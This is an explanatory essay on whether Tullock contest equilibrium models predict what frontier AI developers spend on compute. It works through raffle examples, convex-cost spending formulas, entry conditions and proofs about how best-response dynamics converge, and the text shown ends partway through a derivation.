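# Does the Tullock contest equilibrium predict what AI developers spend on compute?

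## The question, the contestants and the contest model

A Tullock contest is a model from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Several players compete for one prize. Each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and every player pays its own costs whether or not it wins. Economists have applied the model to lobbying, litigation, research and development, and Bitcoin mining. It also seems suited to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the best available capability, because they buy enormous amounts of computing power ("compute") to get ahead of one another and pay for it whether or not they succeed.

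They also keep raising their budgets while watching each other. Meta began 2026 with plans for up to $135 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips). *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026) described the company as racing to catch up after falling behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by late October Meta expected to spend $135–145 billion, so its lowest estimate matched January's highest. Launch dates also suggest that developers watch each other. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the median frontier release by the leading developer, Anthropic, came one week after a rival's. A week is far too short to train a model in response, so if Anthropic was responding, it presumably did so by timing the launch.

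Commentators often compare AI spending to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would gain from restraint. In *从“囚徒困境”到“反身性”*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 龙玥 (Long Yue) writes that the big cloud companies all know the cost of collective overinvestment, but none dares to slow down alone. The dilemma may explain why no company quits, but the textbook version has only two moves, invest or hold back, so it doesn't predict how much each company will spend.

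Tullock's model predicts how much each contestant will spend. In *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024) proved that, under stated conditions, players who keep adjusting their efforts towards the most profitable response reach a single equilibrium. They concluded that this equilibrium is "a reliable predictor of the agents' behavior". Their examples are Bitcoin miners and firms developing drugs and vaccines. Their proof cannot establish whether the conclusion also holds for AI developers, which is an empirical question.

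### Tullock's raffle

Gordon Tullock, an American professor of law and economics, set out the model in 1980. He was studying rent-seeking, the use of resources to win a favour, such as a monopoly licence, instead of to produce something. The game is easiest to picture as a raffle. *That's the ticket* (Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy, 2019) points out that raffles are also where most people meet the game in ordinary life.

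Suppose two firms, A and B, enter a raffle for a prize worth $200, and tickets cost $1 each. A buys 60 tickets and B buys 40. The organizer draws one ticket at random, so A wins with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. Neither firm gets its ticket money back. If A wins, A gains $140 overall and B loses $40. If B wins, B gains $160 overall and A loses $60.

In this example, the tickets are effort, what a contestant puts into the contest. The dollars paid for them are spending, which can change while effort stays the same. At 50 cents a ticket, A's 60 tickets would cost only $30. For an AI developer, effort might be effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it, while spending is the bill. The prize is what winning is worth to a contestant in money, here $200. The success function is the rule that turns 60 and 40 tickets into chances of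 60% and 40%. A common variant first raises each effort to a power r, called the decisiveness. With r at 2, the same lead gives A a chance of 3,600 out of 5,200, or 69%, instead of 60%.

The model can apply to an AI market even if no single firm wins everything. If a firm with 60% of the effort were certain to get 60% of a $200 profit pool, it would receive $120, which is also the expected value of a 60% chance at the full $200. A firm that cares only about expected profit would therefore make the same choice in both cases. Elkind and colleagues write their model in terms of shares of the prize.

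A contestant's best response is the effort that maximizes its expected profit, given what its rivals do. A's best response to B's 40 tickets is about 49. Buying 60 gives A an expected profit of $60 (60% of $200, less the $60 outlay), and buying 49 gives it $61.11. B's best response to A's 60 tickets is to increase its purchase from 40 to about 50. Both would gain little by switching. A overshoots by more than a fifth but loses less than 2% of its expected profit, so even a well-run firm has little reason to hit its best response exactly.

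A best response also doesn't always rise with the rival's effort. If B bought 150 tickets, A should buy only 23, and if B bought 200 or more, A should stay out. In this respect the raffle differs from the prisoner's dilemma and from the race described in much commentary on AI. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, expects Anthropic's lead to put pressure on OpenAI to raise more capital. In a Tullock contest, a rival's large lead can equally be a reason to spend less.

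At an equilibrium, each firm is best-responding to the others, so none can gain by changing its choice alone. In this example each firm buys 50 tickets, because the best response to 50 is 50. Together the firms spend $100 on a prize of $200. Economists call the ratio of total spending to the prize dissipation, and here it is one half.

The last part of the model is the cost of effort. Elkind and colleagues assume that costs are convex, meaning that each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. A flat price of $1 a ticket qualifies, as does a price of $1 for each of the first ten tickets and $1.50 for each of the next ten, which might happen when buyers bid for scarce chips or electricity. A bulk discount violates the assumption. The assumption matters because without convex costs there is in general no equilibrium in which each contestant chooses one definite level of effort.

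### Who the contestants might be

Contestants are harder to count in AI than in a raffle. The obvious American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. In June 2026 Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but said the lead might not last, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout. Chinese laboratories count too if they compete for the same prize. SemiAnalysis names two, Zhipu and MiniMax, that have already sold shares to the public. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race as a contest among three unnamed labs, but he takes that number from a published scenario, not from a count of the industry.

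These companies also spend for reasons outside the contest. Google and Amazon rent computing to other businesses, and much of what they build serves those customers. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon's management as expecting to spend about $220 billion in 2026, most of it for its cloud division. *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI*, in The Next Web, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that cloud revenue would have been higher if capacity had kept up with demand. The article puts the backlog of cloud orders at more than $460 billion. A company with signed orders of that size would build data centres even if it had no rival in AI research.

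In Gan's model, each lab divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research, and only the division matters for the race. His baseline assumes that half of all compute goes to capability research. If that share were right for a company with a $200 billion budget, its contest spending would be $100 billion, and comparing the whole budget with the equilibrium would overstate its effort by a factor of two.

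Contestants also sell compute to each other, which does not happen in Tullock's raffle. Parekh (2026), in *'The Gang's All Here' in AI*, notes that Anthropic is the biggest customer of SpaceX's AI division. A data centre that SpaceX builds and Anthropic rents appears in SpaceX's capital expenditure, but in the contest model it is part of Anthropic's effort.

### Three claims that can come apart

The equilibrium explains what developers spend only if three claims are true: developers at least roughly best-respond to their rivals, repeated best-responding converges to the equilibrium, and the equilibrium, calculated with a realistic prize and realistic costs, matches actual spending. Elkind and colleagues proved a result about convergence. Their remark about prediction also depends on the other two claims, and any of the three can be true while another is false.

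Firms that always best-respond perfectly may never settle at the equilibrium. If the prize is still $200 but A pays $1 a ticket and B pays $9, the equilibrium is 18 tickets for A and 2 for B. Suppose B happens to buy 3. A's best response is about 21, and B then buys less than one ticket (the model allows fractions). A cuts to 8, B raises its purchase to 5, A jumps to 27, and B drops out. A can now win with almost nothing, so it cuts its purchase to a token amount, B returns, and the adjustments start again. Ghosh (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, proved that such alternating moves converge when the contestants have identical costs, and gave an example of a cycle when they do not. The later paper by Elkind and colleagues has the firms adjust gradually instead. If A and B each moved only a small part of the way towards their best response at every step,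 they would reach 18 and 2. They would also converge under fictitious play, in which each firm best-responds to the average of its rival's past efforts instead of the latest one.

With other success functions, the contest may have no equilibrium in definite investments. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models two developers of large language models whose evaluator almost always picks the better product. If the evaluator is sensitive enough to quality differences, relative to the cost of investing, a developer level with its rival gains by moving slightly ahead, and one that has dropped out gains by overtaking the leader. At least one developer therefore always gains by changing its investment, so repeated best responses never settle.

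The convergence theorem can also be correct but irrelevant to a given developer, because it covers only firms that best-respond to their rivals. It would not apply, for example, to a developer that always spends half of last year's revenue on compute, whatever its rivals do.

In laboratory experiments, people have moved towards best responses and still spent more than the equilibrium. Chowdhury and colleagues put 192 participants in Britain and the United States into groups of four, each group playing 30 rounds for a prize of 160 pence, with an equilibrium bid of 30. Bids moved towards best responses faster when the game was a visible raffle with numbered tickets than when it was explained as a formula. The median raffle group approached the equilibrium bid, but over all rounds the average bid was about 41 pence in the raffle and 52 in the formula version. An equilibrium forecast of total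 spending would have been too low by about a quarter in the raffle and about two fifths in the formula version.

Developers can also spend the equilibrium amount without responding to their rivals. Suppose the boards of A and B both cap compute spending at a quarter of the prize, as a rule of thumb. Each then spends $50, which is exactly the equilibrium. A single match is therefore weak evidence for the model, and it is weaker still because nobody can observe the prize. Spending of $50 billion each by two identical firms fits a prize of $200 billion, and spending of $100 billion each would fit a prize of $400 billion equally well. Comparing spending with the equilibrium tests the model only if the estimate of the prize comes from something other than that spending.

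### What a working prediction would be good for

If developers behave like contestants in equilibrium, the model also predicts how they would respond to circumstances that have not yet arisen, such as a change in chip prices. In the two-firm raffle, halving the ticket price for both firms doubles their purchases to 100 tickets each and leaves their spending at $50 each, so cheaper chips would mean more compute for the same money. If only A gets the lower price, perhaps because it designs its own chips, both firms' spending falls to about $44 each, and A wins two times out of three. Doubling the prize doubles spending. The boards that use a rule of thumb would also double their spending if the prize doubled, but after a one-sided price cut they would wrongly go on spending $50 each.

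Total spending also matters to people outside the industry. Dickson et al. observe that explaining dissipation helps to estimate the social losses from contests, since resources spent on winning a prize are not available for other uses. It is debatable how far this applies to AI, because a data centre built for a losing model, unlike a losing raffle ticket, keeps some value if it can still serve customers.

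The number of rivals may be the most interesting case because it could change abruptly. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a crash like those in railway history could let dominant firms absorb their competitors unless regulators act first. With four identical firms in the $200 raffle, each spends $37.50 and the total is $150. With two, each spends $50 and the total is $100. The raffle therefore implies that consolidation would lower the industry's spending but raise each survivor's. In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided that the industry's overall risk of catastrophe does not depend on how many there are. The two results do not flatly contradict each other, because Gan's labs choose what share of their compute to devote to research, not how much compute to buy. If several developers did fail or merge, the survivors'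 budgets and research shares would be among the better evidence on which model describes them.

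## How to solve for equilibrium spending when costs are convex

Let xᵢ stand for the effort of firm i, X for the total effort of all firms including i, and pᵢ = xᵢ/X for the firm's chance of winning. If the prize is V and the effort costs cᵢ(xᵢ), the firm's expected profit is

V·xᵢ/X − cᵢ(xᵢ)

In a raffle, each new ticket dilutes the tickets that a firm already holds. One more unit of effort therefore raises the firm's chance by only (1 − pᵢ)/X, so a firm with 80% of the tickets gains a fifth as much from another one as a newcomer would. Expanding pays until that gain, multiplied by the prize, no longer exceeds the marginal cost, which is the cost of the next unit, written cᵢ′(xᵢ). A firm that takes part is therefore best-responding when

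V·(1 − pᵢ)/X = cᵢ′(xᵢ)

Economists call this the first-order condition. In the raffle for $200 with two firms and $1 tickets, it holds when each firm buys 50 tickets, because 200 × 0.5/100 = 1.

As a firm increases its effort, the left-hand side falls because both X and pᵢ grow. With convex costs the right-hand side never falls, so the two sides can be equal at only one level of effort, where profit is highest. If even the first unit of effort costs more than it brings in, the firm's best response is to stay out. When no rival makes any effort, no best response exists, because any positive effort wins for certain and the firm could always win with less. Elkind and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the firm then makes some small positive effort.

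### Why there is only one equilibrium

Even when each firm has a single best response, more than one set of efforts could be an equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, rule this out with a short argument. For any total effort X, they use the first-order condition to find the share of X a firm would hold if it were best-responding. This share falls as X rises, because each unit of effort then adds less to the chance of winning.

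The next step is to add up the shares of total spending, X, that all the firms would want. When X is close to zero, each firm would want nearly all of it, so the shares of five firms add up to nearly 500%. When X is very large, they add up to less than 100%. Actual shares must add up to exactly 100%, and because the sum falls continuously as X rises, this happens at only one value of X. In the $200 raffle, each of the two firms has a share of 1 − X/200, so their shares add up to 1 only when X is $100.

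Convexity makes each firm's share fall steadily as total spending X rises. If marginal cost dropped as a firm grew, a large share and a small one could both satisfy its first-order condition at the same X, and the sum of all firms' shares could reach 100% more than once or jump past it.

The same argument gives a way to compute the equilibrium when the firms are too different for a simple formula. One guesses X, adds up the shares, and raises the guess if they total more than 100% or lowers it if they total less. In *The Complexity of Tullock Contests*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) use a search of this kind and show that it converges quickly.

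A single equilibrium also limits what the firms could agree on. In the two-firm raffle, buying 10 tickets each would give both firms an expected profit of $90 instead of $50. But a firm that expected its rival to buy 10 could buy 35 and expect a profit of about $121. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, show that the same incentive limits even a go-between who chooses both firms' efforts. In broad classes of two-player contests, if the equilibrium is strict, meaning that any other choice would leave a firm worse off, the go-between cannot sustain any other outcome unless it can punish a firm that walks away. So the equilibrium is a poor guide to spending by developers who have an enforceable agreement, but it may still hold if they talk extensively without one.

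### How spending depends on the chance of winning

The first-order condition is more useful when costs have a specific form. Suppose effort x costs k·xᵃ, where k sets the general level of costs and the cost exponent a sets how steeply they rise, and the success function has decisiveness r.

A firm that raises its effort by 1% raises its bill by about a%. Its chance of winning rises by about r·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) percentage points. With r at 1 and a 20% chance, for example, the increase is 0.16 points. At the best response the extra chance is worth exactly what it costs, so a·Cᵢ = r·V·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where Cᵢ is the firm's spending. Dividing by a gives

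Cᵢ = (r/a)·V·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

This relation holds for every firm that takes part, even if k differs between firms, as long as they all have the same prize, decisiveness and cost exponent.

Summing spending across firms gives the total, which Cornes and Hartley derive for constant unit costs. Dissipation, the share of the prize that firms spend, is r/a times one minus the sum of their squared chances of winning. That sum is the Herfindahl index, a common measure of market concentration. When firms are more unequal, the index is higher and they spend less of the prize. Dissipation is highest when all n firms are identical, at (r/a)(n − 1)/n.

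Real cost curves are unlikely to be exact power functions, but the relation still holds if a is the ratio of marginal to average cost at the firm's chosen effort. If a developer's compute costs $1 a unit on average and $1.50 for the last unit, a is 1.5. Defined this way, a can differ between firms and change as they grow.

### Identical developers

With n identical firms, each has a chance of 1/n, and the relation becomes

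C = (r/a)·V·(n − 1)/n²

With a prize of $1 trillion, five developers, r = 1 and constant unit costs (a = 1), each developer spends $160 billion in equilibrium. Together they spend $800 billion, or 80% of the prize, and each expects a profit of $40 billion. If one developer raised its effort by a quarter, its spending would rise by $40 billion, but its chance of winning would rise only from 20% to 23.8%, an increase worth $38 billion.

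Quadratic costs (a = 2) halve equilibrium spending to $80 billion per developer and $400 billion in total. The last unit of effort now costs twice as much as the average unit, so each developer stops expanding at half the spending it would reach with linear costs. Each expects a profit of $120 billion. Steeply rising costs leave the developers better off as a group because they make it more expensive to outbid one another.

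The formula does not include k, the level of costs, so a price change that affects every firm alters their effort but not their spending, as in the raffle. Under quadratic costs, for example, doubling k would cut effort by 29% and leave spending unchanged. A tax on chips that raised every developer's costs in the same proportion would therefore slow the growth of compute without changing total budgets. *The Economic Cost of Bitcoin Mining* (Thum, 2018) makes the same argument about electricity. Miners who move their machines to places with cheap power, such as Iceland, save nothing as a group, because they and new competitors spend the savings on more computing.

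So far the number of firms has been fixed, but Thum's model lets new competitors enter. Each miner also pays a fixed cost to take part, and miners keep entering until expected profits are zero. When r/a is 1, each firm expects V/n² before fixed costs. In the AI example, five developers would exactly break even if taking part cost $40 billion each, and ten would if it cost $10 billion each. In both cases total spending, including fixed costs, equals the whole $1 trillion. An analyst who assumes free entry will therefore predict higher total spending than one who takes the present five developers as given.

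The formula also depends on r and a only through their ratio, so spending of $80 billion each fits r = 1 with quadratic costs as well as it fits r = ½ with constant unit costs. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018) note in *Bitcoin* that the two exponents are interchangeable in this way in a model of miners. The unknown prize adds to the ambiguity. Separating r from a would require data on compute as well as spending. One could then estimate a from how spending grows with compute, and r from how success grows with compute.

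### Turning diminishing returns into rising costs

The interchangeability arises because, with r = ½, a firm that quadruples its compute only doubles its weight in the contest. If we treat that weight as the firm's number of raffle tickets, two tickets take four times as much compute as one, and three take nine times as much. The cost of tickets is therefore quadratic even if compute sells at a flat price.

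Let y = xʳ be the number of tickets that effort x produces. The chance of winning is then the firm's share of all tickets, as in the plain raffle, and the cost k·xᵃ becomes k·y^(a/r), which is convex when a ≥ r. Elkind and colleagues, like Ghosh, extend the method beyond power functions. If effort produces tickets at a constant or diminishing rate and the cost of effort is convex, the cost of tickets is convex too, because each extra ticket takes at least as much effort as the last and each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last.

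In Gan's model of AI development, research compute has diminishing returns. Quadrupling it only doubles the pace at which capability advances, an assumption Gan does not estimate from data. If developers bought compute at a flat price and their chances of winning were proportional to their pace, the contest would have quadratic costs, and the predicted spending for five developers would be $80 billion each instead of $160 billion. (This calculation borrows only Gan's research technology, since the labs in his model compete over arrival dates.) The cost exponent depends on how effort is measured. It is 1 if effort means compute and 2 if effort means pace, so an estimate of a is meaningless without an r for the same measure of effort.

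### Two developers with different costs

Now suppose one firm pays $1 per unit of effort and its only rival pays β dollars, with r = 1 and constant unit costs. The two firms' chances of winning add up to 1, so p(1 − p) is the same for both, and they spend the same amount. The firm with the lower cost gets β times as much effort for that amount. Its chance of winning is therefore β/(1 + β), its rival's is 1/(1 + β), and each spends V·β/(1 + β)².

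With β = 2 and a prize of $1 trillion, each firm spends $222 billion. The lower-cost firm has a 67% chance of winning and an expected profit of $444 billion, while its rival has a 33% chance and an expected profit of $111 billion. Identical firms would have spent $250 billion each. The weaker firm spends less because it gets little for its money, which lets the stronger firm spend less too.

Convex costs shrink the advantage of the firm with lower costs, because doubling its spending no longer doubles its effort. With quadratic costs, and k still twice as high for one firm, each firm spends $121 billion. The firm with the lower k has a 59% chance of winning and the other has 41%, so a two-to-one cost advantage gives odds of only about 1.4 to one.

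The firms may also value the prize differently, perhaps because one already has a large business that a better model would improve. Baik (2004), in *Two-Player Asymmetric Contests with Ratio-Form Contest Success Functions*, shows that two contestants each spend the same fraction of their own valuation of the prize, and that this fraction never exceeds one half. A firm that values the prize at $2 trillion would spend twice as much as a rival that values it at $1 trillion. Equal budgets in a two-firm race therefore don't show which firm is ahead, but unequal budgets would suggest that the firms value the prize differently or that the model is wrong.

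### Who stays out

With three or more firms, some may not compete. Under constant unit costs and r = 1, the first-order condition rearranges to pᵢ = 1 − cᵢ·X/V, where cᵢ is now the firm's cost per unit. A firm stays out if its unit cost is higher than V/X, the prize money per unit of total effort, because it would lose money on its first unit.

Because the active firms' chances of winning add up to 1, the cut-off equals the sum of their unit costs divided by the number of active firms minus one. Suppose four firms have unit costs of 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 3. If only the two cheapest were active, the cut-off would be 2.2, so the firm with a cost of 1.5 would join them. With three active, the cut-off is 3.7/2 = 1.85, and the firm with a cost of 3 stays out. The other three firms' chances of winning are 1 − 1/1.85 = 46%, 1 − 1.2/1.85 = 35%, and 1 − 1.5/1.85 = 19%.

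Arnosti and Weinberg give a rule of thumb that leads to the same answer. A firm takes part only if the percentages by which its cheaper rivals' costs fall below its own add up to less than 100. For the firm with a cost of 3, they are 67, 60 and 50, which add up to 177, so it stays out. For the firm with a cost of 1.5, they are 33 and 20, which add up to 53, so it takes part. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) extends the solution to firms that value the prize differently. Entry then depends on a firm's unit cost divided by its own valuation, so a high-cost developer may still compete if it expects enough from winning.

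A large subsidy can have no effect on the spending of a firm whose cost is above the cut-off. If a subsidy lowered the fourth firm's cost from 3 to 1.9, the firm would still spend nothing. It would enter once its cost fell below 1.85, at first with very little effort.

The result depends heavily on unit costs being constant. If costs are quadratic, the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing, so no firm stays out. The table compares the two cases for a prize of $1 trillion, r = 1 and the same four values of k.

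| Cost level (k) | Chance if a = 1 | Spending if a = 1 | Chance if a = 2 | Spending if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | $248bn | 33% | $110bn |
| 1.2 | 35% | $228bn | 29% | $103bn |
| 1.5 | 19% | $153bn | 24% | $92bn |
| 3 | 0% | $0 | 14% | $60bn |

Cornes and Hartley doubt the quadratic case at very low effort because it implies that a tiny contestant gets almost unlimited results per dollar. They propose a function with diminishing returns and a positive cost for the first unit, which again allows weak firms to drop out. Their objection seems reasonable for frontier AI, where a few dollars of compute buy nothing that could win. If the assumed start of the cost curve is wrong, a prediction about the leading developers may still hold, but a prediction about the number of developers probably won't.

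### Testing relative spending without knowing the prize

If two developers face the same V, r and a, all three cancel when one divides the first developer's spending by the second's:

C₁/C₂ = p₁(1 − p₁) / [p₂(1 − p₂)]

This requires estimating each developer's chance of winning instead of the value of winning. Forecasts or market shares might provide those estimates, but the test would be circular if the estimates were derived from the developers' budgets.

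The ratio implies that budgets should be more equal than chances of winning. In the table's first case, the leader is 2.4 times as likely to win as the third firm but spends only 1.6 times as much. A stronger firm therefore pays less for each percentage point of its chance, $5.4 billion for the leader against $8.1 billion for the third firm. Spending also peaks at a 50% chance, so a developer with a 70% chance should spend no more than one with a 30% chance, and if a dominant developer pulled further ahead, its budget should shrink.

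A failure of the test would be harder to interpret than a success. If a developer values the prize at twice what its rivals do, the relation predicts that it will spend twice as much at the same chance of winning. A developer that spends too much for its chances might therefore be misjudging the contest, or it might value the prize more. Differences in *a* could also explain a failure, for example if one developer faces tighter limits on electricity than another.

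### What goes wrong without convex costs

As bulk discounts grow, these results weaken and eventually fail. The spending relation still holds for any firm that is active in an equilibrium, but satisfying it no longer guarantees a profit. A firm's expected prize covers its spending only if its chance of winning is at least 1 − a/r. Every firm meets this condition when costs are convex and r = 1. When r/a is 1.25, each active firm needs at least a 20% chance of winning, so at most five firms can be active.

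Suppose five identical developers have r = 1 and a = 0.8, so that doubling effort raises costs by only 74%. In one equilibrium, all five are active, each spending $200 billion and expecting no profit. There are also equilibria in which only four or only three take part, by a theorem of Cornes and Hartley. The active firms would then spend $234 billion or $278 billion each, and the others would stay out because entering would lose them money. The model doesn't determine how many firms will compete, or which ones. Cornes and Hartley add that when firms differ, an excluded firm may be more efficient than some of the active ones. A forecaster would then need to know the industry's history as well as its costs.

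At other values, there is no equilibrium in which each firm chooses a single effort level. Suppose r/a is 1.5 and one of two firms gets more than twice as many tickets as the other for the same outlay. In equilibrium both would spend the same, as two firms always do, so the weaker firm would have less than a one-in-three chance of winning. It needs at least a one-in-three chance to break even, so it quits. The stronger firm, now alone, cuts its effort to almost nothing, and the weaker one comes back. Once r/a exceeds 2, every active firm would need more than a 50% chance, which two firms can't both have, so even identical firms have no such equilibrium.

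For firms with values between 1 and 2, finding out whether an equilibrium exists requires checking which groups of firms could be active together. He et al. prove that this problem is NP-complete when there are many such firms, so no known method stays fast as their number grows. This matters much more for Bitcoin, which has thousands of miners, than for AI, because five developers form only 32 possible groups and a computer can check them all.

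Convex costs also do not guarantee an equilibrium if the success function is too steep. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* models two developers who pay a constant unit cost, which counts as convex. Their chances of winning follow an S-shaped curve in the difference between their investments. When they invest equally, the slope of that curve is a quarter of the evaluator's sensitivity. With the prize set at 1, the equilibrium disappears once this slope exceeds the unit cost. The method of turning returns into costs does not work here, because no change of units makes chances that depend on a difference behave like shares of a total. An analyst who applies the formulas to AI developers must therefore justify the success function as well as the cost curve.

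## When repeated best responses reach the equilibrium

Calculating the equilibrium requires knowing every firm's costs and how much each firm values the prize. Firms rarely know this about each other, so they are unlikely to calculate the equilibrium and go straight to it. They might still reach it by trial and error if each keeps adjusting its effort to what its rivals do. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025), a survey of markets in which learning algorithms compete, warns that the existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee that repeated adjustment will reach it. Depending on the game, the adjustment can settle down, cycle for ever or become chaotic.

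In a Tullock contest with convex costs, whether repeated best responses reach the equilibrium depends on which firms move at the same time, how far each one moves, and how strongly a firm reacts to its rivals.

### How strongly a firm reacts to its rivals

Let the prize be 1, so that costs are fractions of the prize. If a firm's rivals make a total effort of s, its best response y satisfies the first-order condition

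s/(y + s)² = c′(y)

Elkind and colleagues differentiate this condition to find how much the best response changes when s rises slightly:

dy/ds = (y − s) / (2s + (y + s)³·c″(y))

Here c″(y) is the rate at which marginal cost rises, which is zero when unit costs are constant. The slope is positive if the best response exceeds the rivals' total effort and negative if it is smaller. In the raffle for $200, a firm whose rival has 40 tickets should add roughly an eighth of a ticket for each extra ticket the rival buys, while a firm whose rival has 150 should cut back by about 0.4 of a ticket. With three or more identical firms, each contributes less than half the total effort at the equilibrium, so each should reduce its effort when the others raise theirs.

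Convex costs make the denominator larger and the reaction weaker. When each unit of effort costs much more than the last, a firm changes its effort less in response to its rivals.

### One firm at a time

In the simplest case, two identical firms take turns, and each moves all the way to its best response. If A starts with 10 tickets in the $200 raffle with $1 tickets, B's best response is to buy 34.7. A then buys 48.6, and B buys 49.99. A's next purchase is within a millionth of a ticket of the equilibrium, which is 50.

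Convergence is this fast because the slope is zero when y equals s. Near the equilibrium, a small error by one firm causes a much smaller error in the other's response, roughly proportional to the square of the first, so the number of correct digits about doubles with every move. Ghosh and Goldberg (2023) proved this for constant unit costs in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, and Ghosh extended the result to convex costs. The number of moves grows with log log(1/ε), where ε is the fraction of its best possible profit that a firm may still be missing. When ε is one in a billion, this term is about five. A very low starting effort adds a similar term.

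With three or more firms, the model needs a rule for who moves next, and both papers choose the firm at random. For n identical firms with constant unit costs, Ghosh and Goldberg show that about n·log(n/εδ) moves are enough, where δ is the chance of needing longer. Each extra digit of accuracy therefore takes a number of additional moves proportional to n. For convex costs, Ghosh proves a weaker bound, in which n² log n replaces the first n, but his simulations suggest that the true figure is closer to n. Identical firms converge under any order in which every firm keeps getting turns, so the order affects only how fast they converge.

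The proof for constant unit costs builds on Ewerhart (2017), in *The lottery contest is a best-response potential game*. A best-response potential is a single function of everyone's efforts that each firm optimizes, without intending to, whenever it best-responds. With a prize and a unit cost of 1, Ghosh and Goldberg use a version that is, apart from a constant,

f = X³/3 − (the sum of xᵢ·xⱼ over all pairs of firms)

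When firm i alone changes its effort, f changes at the rate X² − s. This rate is negative when X is below √s and positive when X is above it, so f is lowest when the firm chooses √s − s, which is its best response. Each best response that changes a firm's effort therefore lowers f, and the firms cannot cycle because returning to earlier efforts would require f to rise. The argument does not cover every profitable move, because a firm that overshoots its best response can increase its profit and still raise f.

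With general convex costs there is no formula for the best response, so Ghosh tracks each firm's error, the gap between its effort and its equilibrium effort. Once efforts are no longer very low, a firm that moves ends up with an error opposite in sign to its rivals' combined error and at most half as large. Suppose three firms are 4 tickets too high, 2 too high and 3 too low. The first firm's rivals are 1 ticket too low in total, so if it moves, it ends up between 0 and half a ticket too high. Ghosh adds up the positive and negative errors separately and shows that the larger sum, ignoring sign, never grows. In this example it falls from 6 to 3.

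Neither argument covers firms with different costs. Such firms can cycle, as the two paying $1 and $9 a ticket did in the earlier example. Ghosh and Goldberg construct a cycle for two firms whose costs differ by a factor of 6.25, and report that their simulations converged at smaller ratios. The slope formula gives a slightly lower threshold. If one firm's unit cost is d times the other's, a small error near the equilibrium is multiplied by −(d − 1)²/4d each time both firms have moved, so errors grow once d exceeds 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. At a ratio of 6 they grow by only 4% per round, which could easily be missed in a simulation.

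These cycles can be large or small. In one example from Ghosh and Goldberg, where one firm's costs are ten times the other's, the stronger firm's effort passes through almost zero, 21% and 159% of its equilibrium level. In another example from Ghosh, with a cost ratio of twenty and a cost exponent of 1.2, the weaker firm stays within about 3% of its equilibrium effort and the stronger one within 1.4%. Those firms never converge, but the equilibrium would still predict both firms' efforts almost correctly. Ghosh also observed in simulations that cycles become less likely as costs become more convex, though he did not prove it.

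### All firms moving gradually

A company cannot usually double its computing capacity overnight. Elkind and colleagues argue that a Bitcoin miner buys equipment gradually and a drug developer hires researchers gradually, so rivals have time to react before either reaches its best response. They therefore assume that every firm moves continuously, at a speed equal to the gap between its best response and its current effort:

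dx/dt = y − x

In this version, each firm continuously adjusts its spending toward its best response, at a rate that would close 63% of the gap in one unit of time if its rivals' spending stayed fixed. Firms that adjust this way converge to the equilibrium for any convex costs, however much those costs differ between firms.

A firm's regret is the extra profit it could make by switching to its best response immediately. In the raffle where A holds 60 tickets and B holds 40, A's regret is $1.11 and B's is 91 cents. The proof tracks R, the sum of all firms' regrets, which is zero only at the equilibrium. A firm that reduces its own regret also changes what its rivals could gain by switching, so it isn't obvious that R must fall.

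The firms' actual shares of the prize always add up to 1, so total regret is

R = Σ y/(y + s) − Σ c(y) + Σ c(x) − 1

where each sum runs over all firms. Elkind and colleagues then calculate how fast R changes. They can ignore the movement of the best responses themselves, because a firm's profit is flat at its maximum and a small shift there makes no difference. Convexity deals with the costs. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so c(y) is at least c(x) + (y − x)·c′(x). After these two steps, they are left with

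dR/dt + R ≤ −Σ p·(1 − σ/(y + s))²

where σ is the sum of all the best responses and p is a firm's share of that sum. The right-hand side is minus a weighted sum of squares, so it can never be positive. Total regret therefore falls at a rate of at least R, which means that

R(t) ≤ R(0)·e^(−t)

At most 5% of the original regret remains after three units of time, and less than 0.1% after seven. No general guarantee can be much better, because R falls exactly as e^(−2t) for two identical firms that start with equal efforts.

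Earlier proofs used the same measure of regret for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Those proofs do not extend to zero-sum games with three or more players, but the argument here works for any number of contestants because of how a Tullock contest divides the prize.

The guarantee is about lost profit, but an analyst of AI developers wants to predict spending. In the raffle with 60 and 40 tickets, total regret is 1% of the prize, yet each firm's spending is 20% away from the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap in effort, so regret has to fall to a hundredth for the gap to fall to a tenth. The theorem guarantees that reduction in regret within 4.6 units of time, twice the limit it gives for cutting regret to a tenth.

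### When firms move in steps

Companies often set budgets at intervals, so their spending may change in steps instead of continuously. In each period, a company closes some fraction of the gap between its current spending and its best response. This fraction is the step size, and a step size of 1 takes the company all the way to its best response.

Suppose n identical firms all make full jumps at the same time, each responding to its rivals' efforts in the previous period. Their costs are k·xᵃ. At the equilibrium, each firm's rivals make n − 1 times its own effort, and the slope formula becomes

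dy/ds = −(n − 2) / [(n − 1)·(2 + n(a − 1))]

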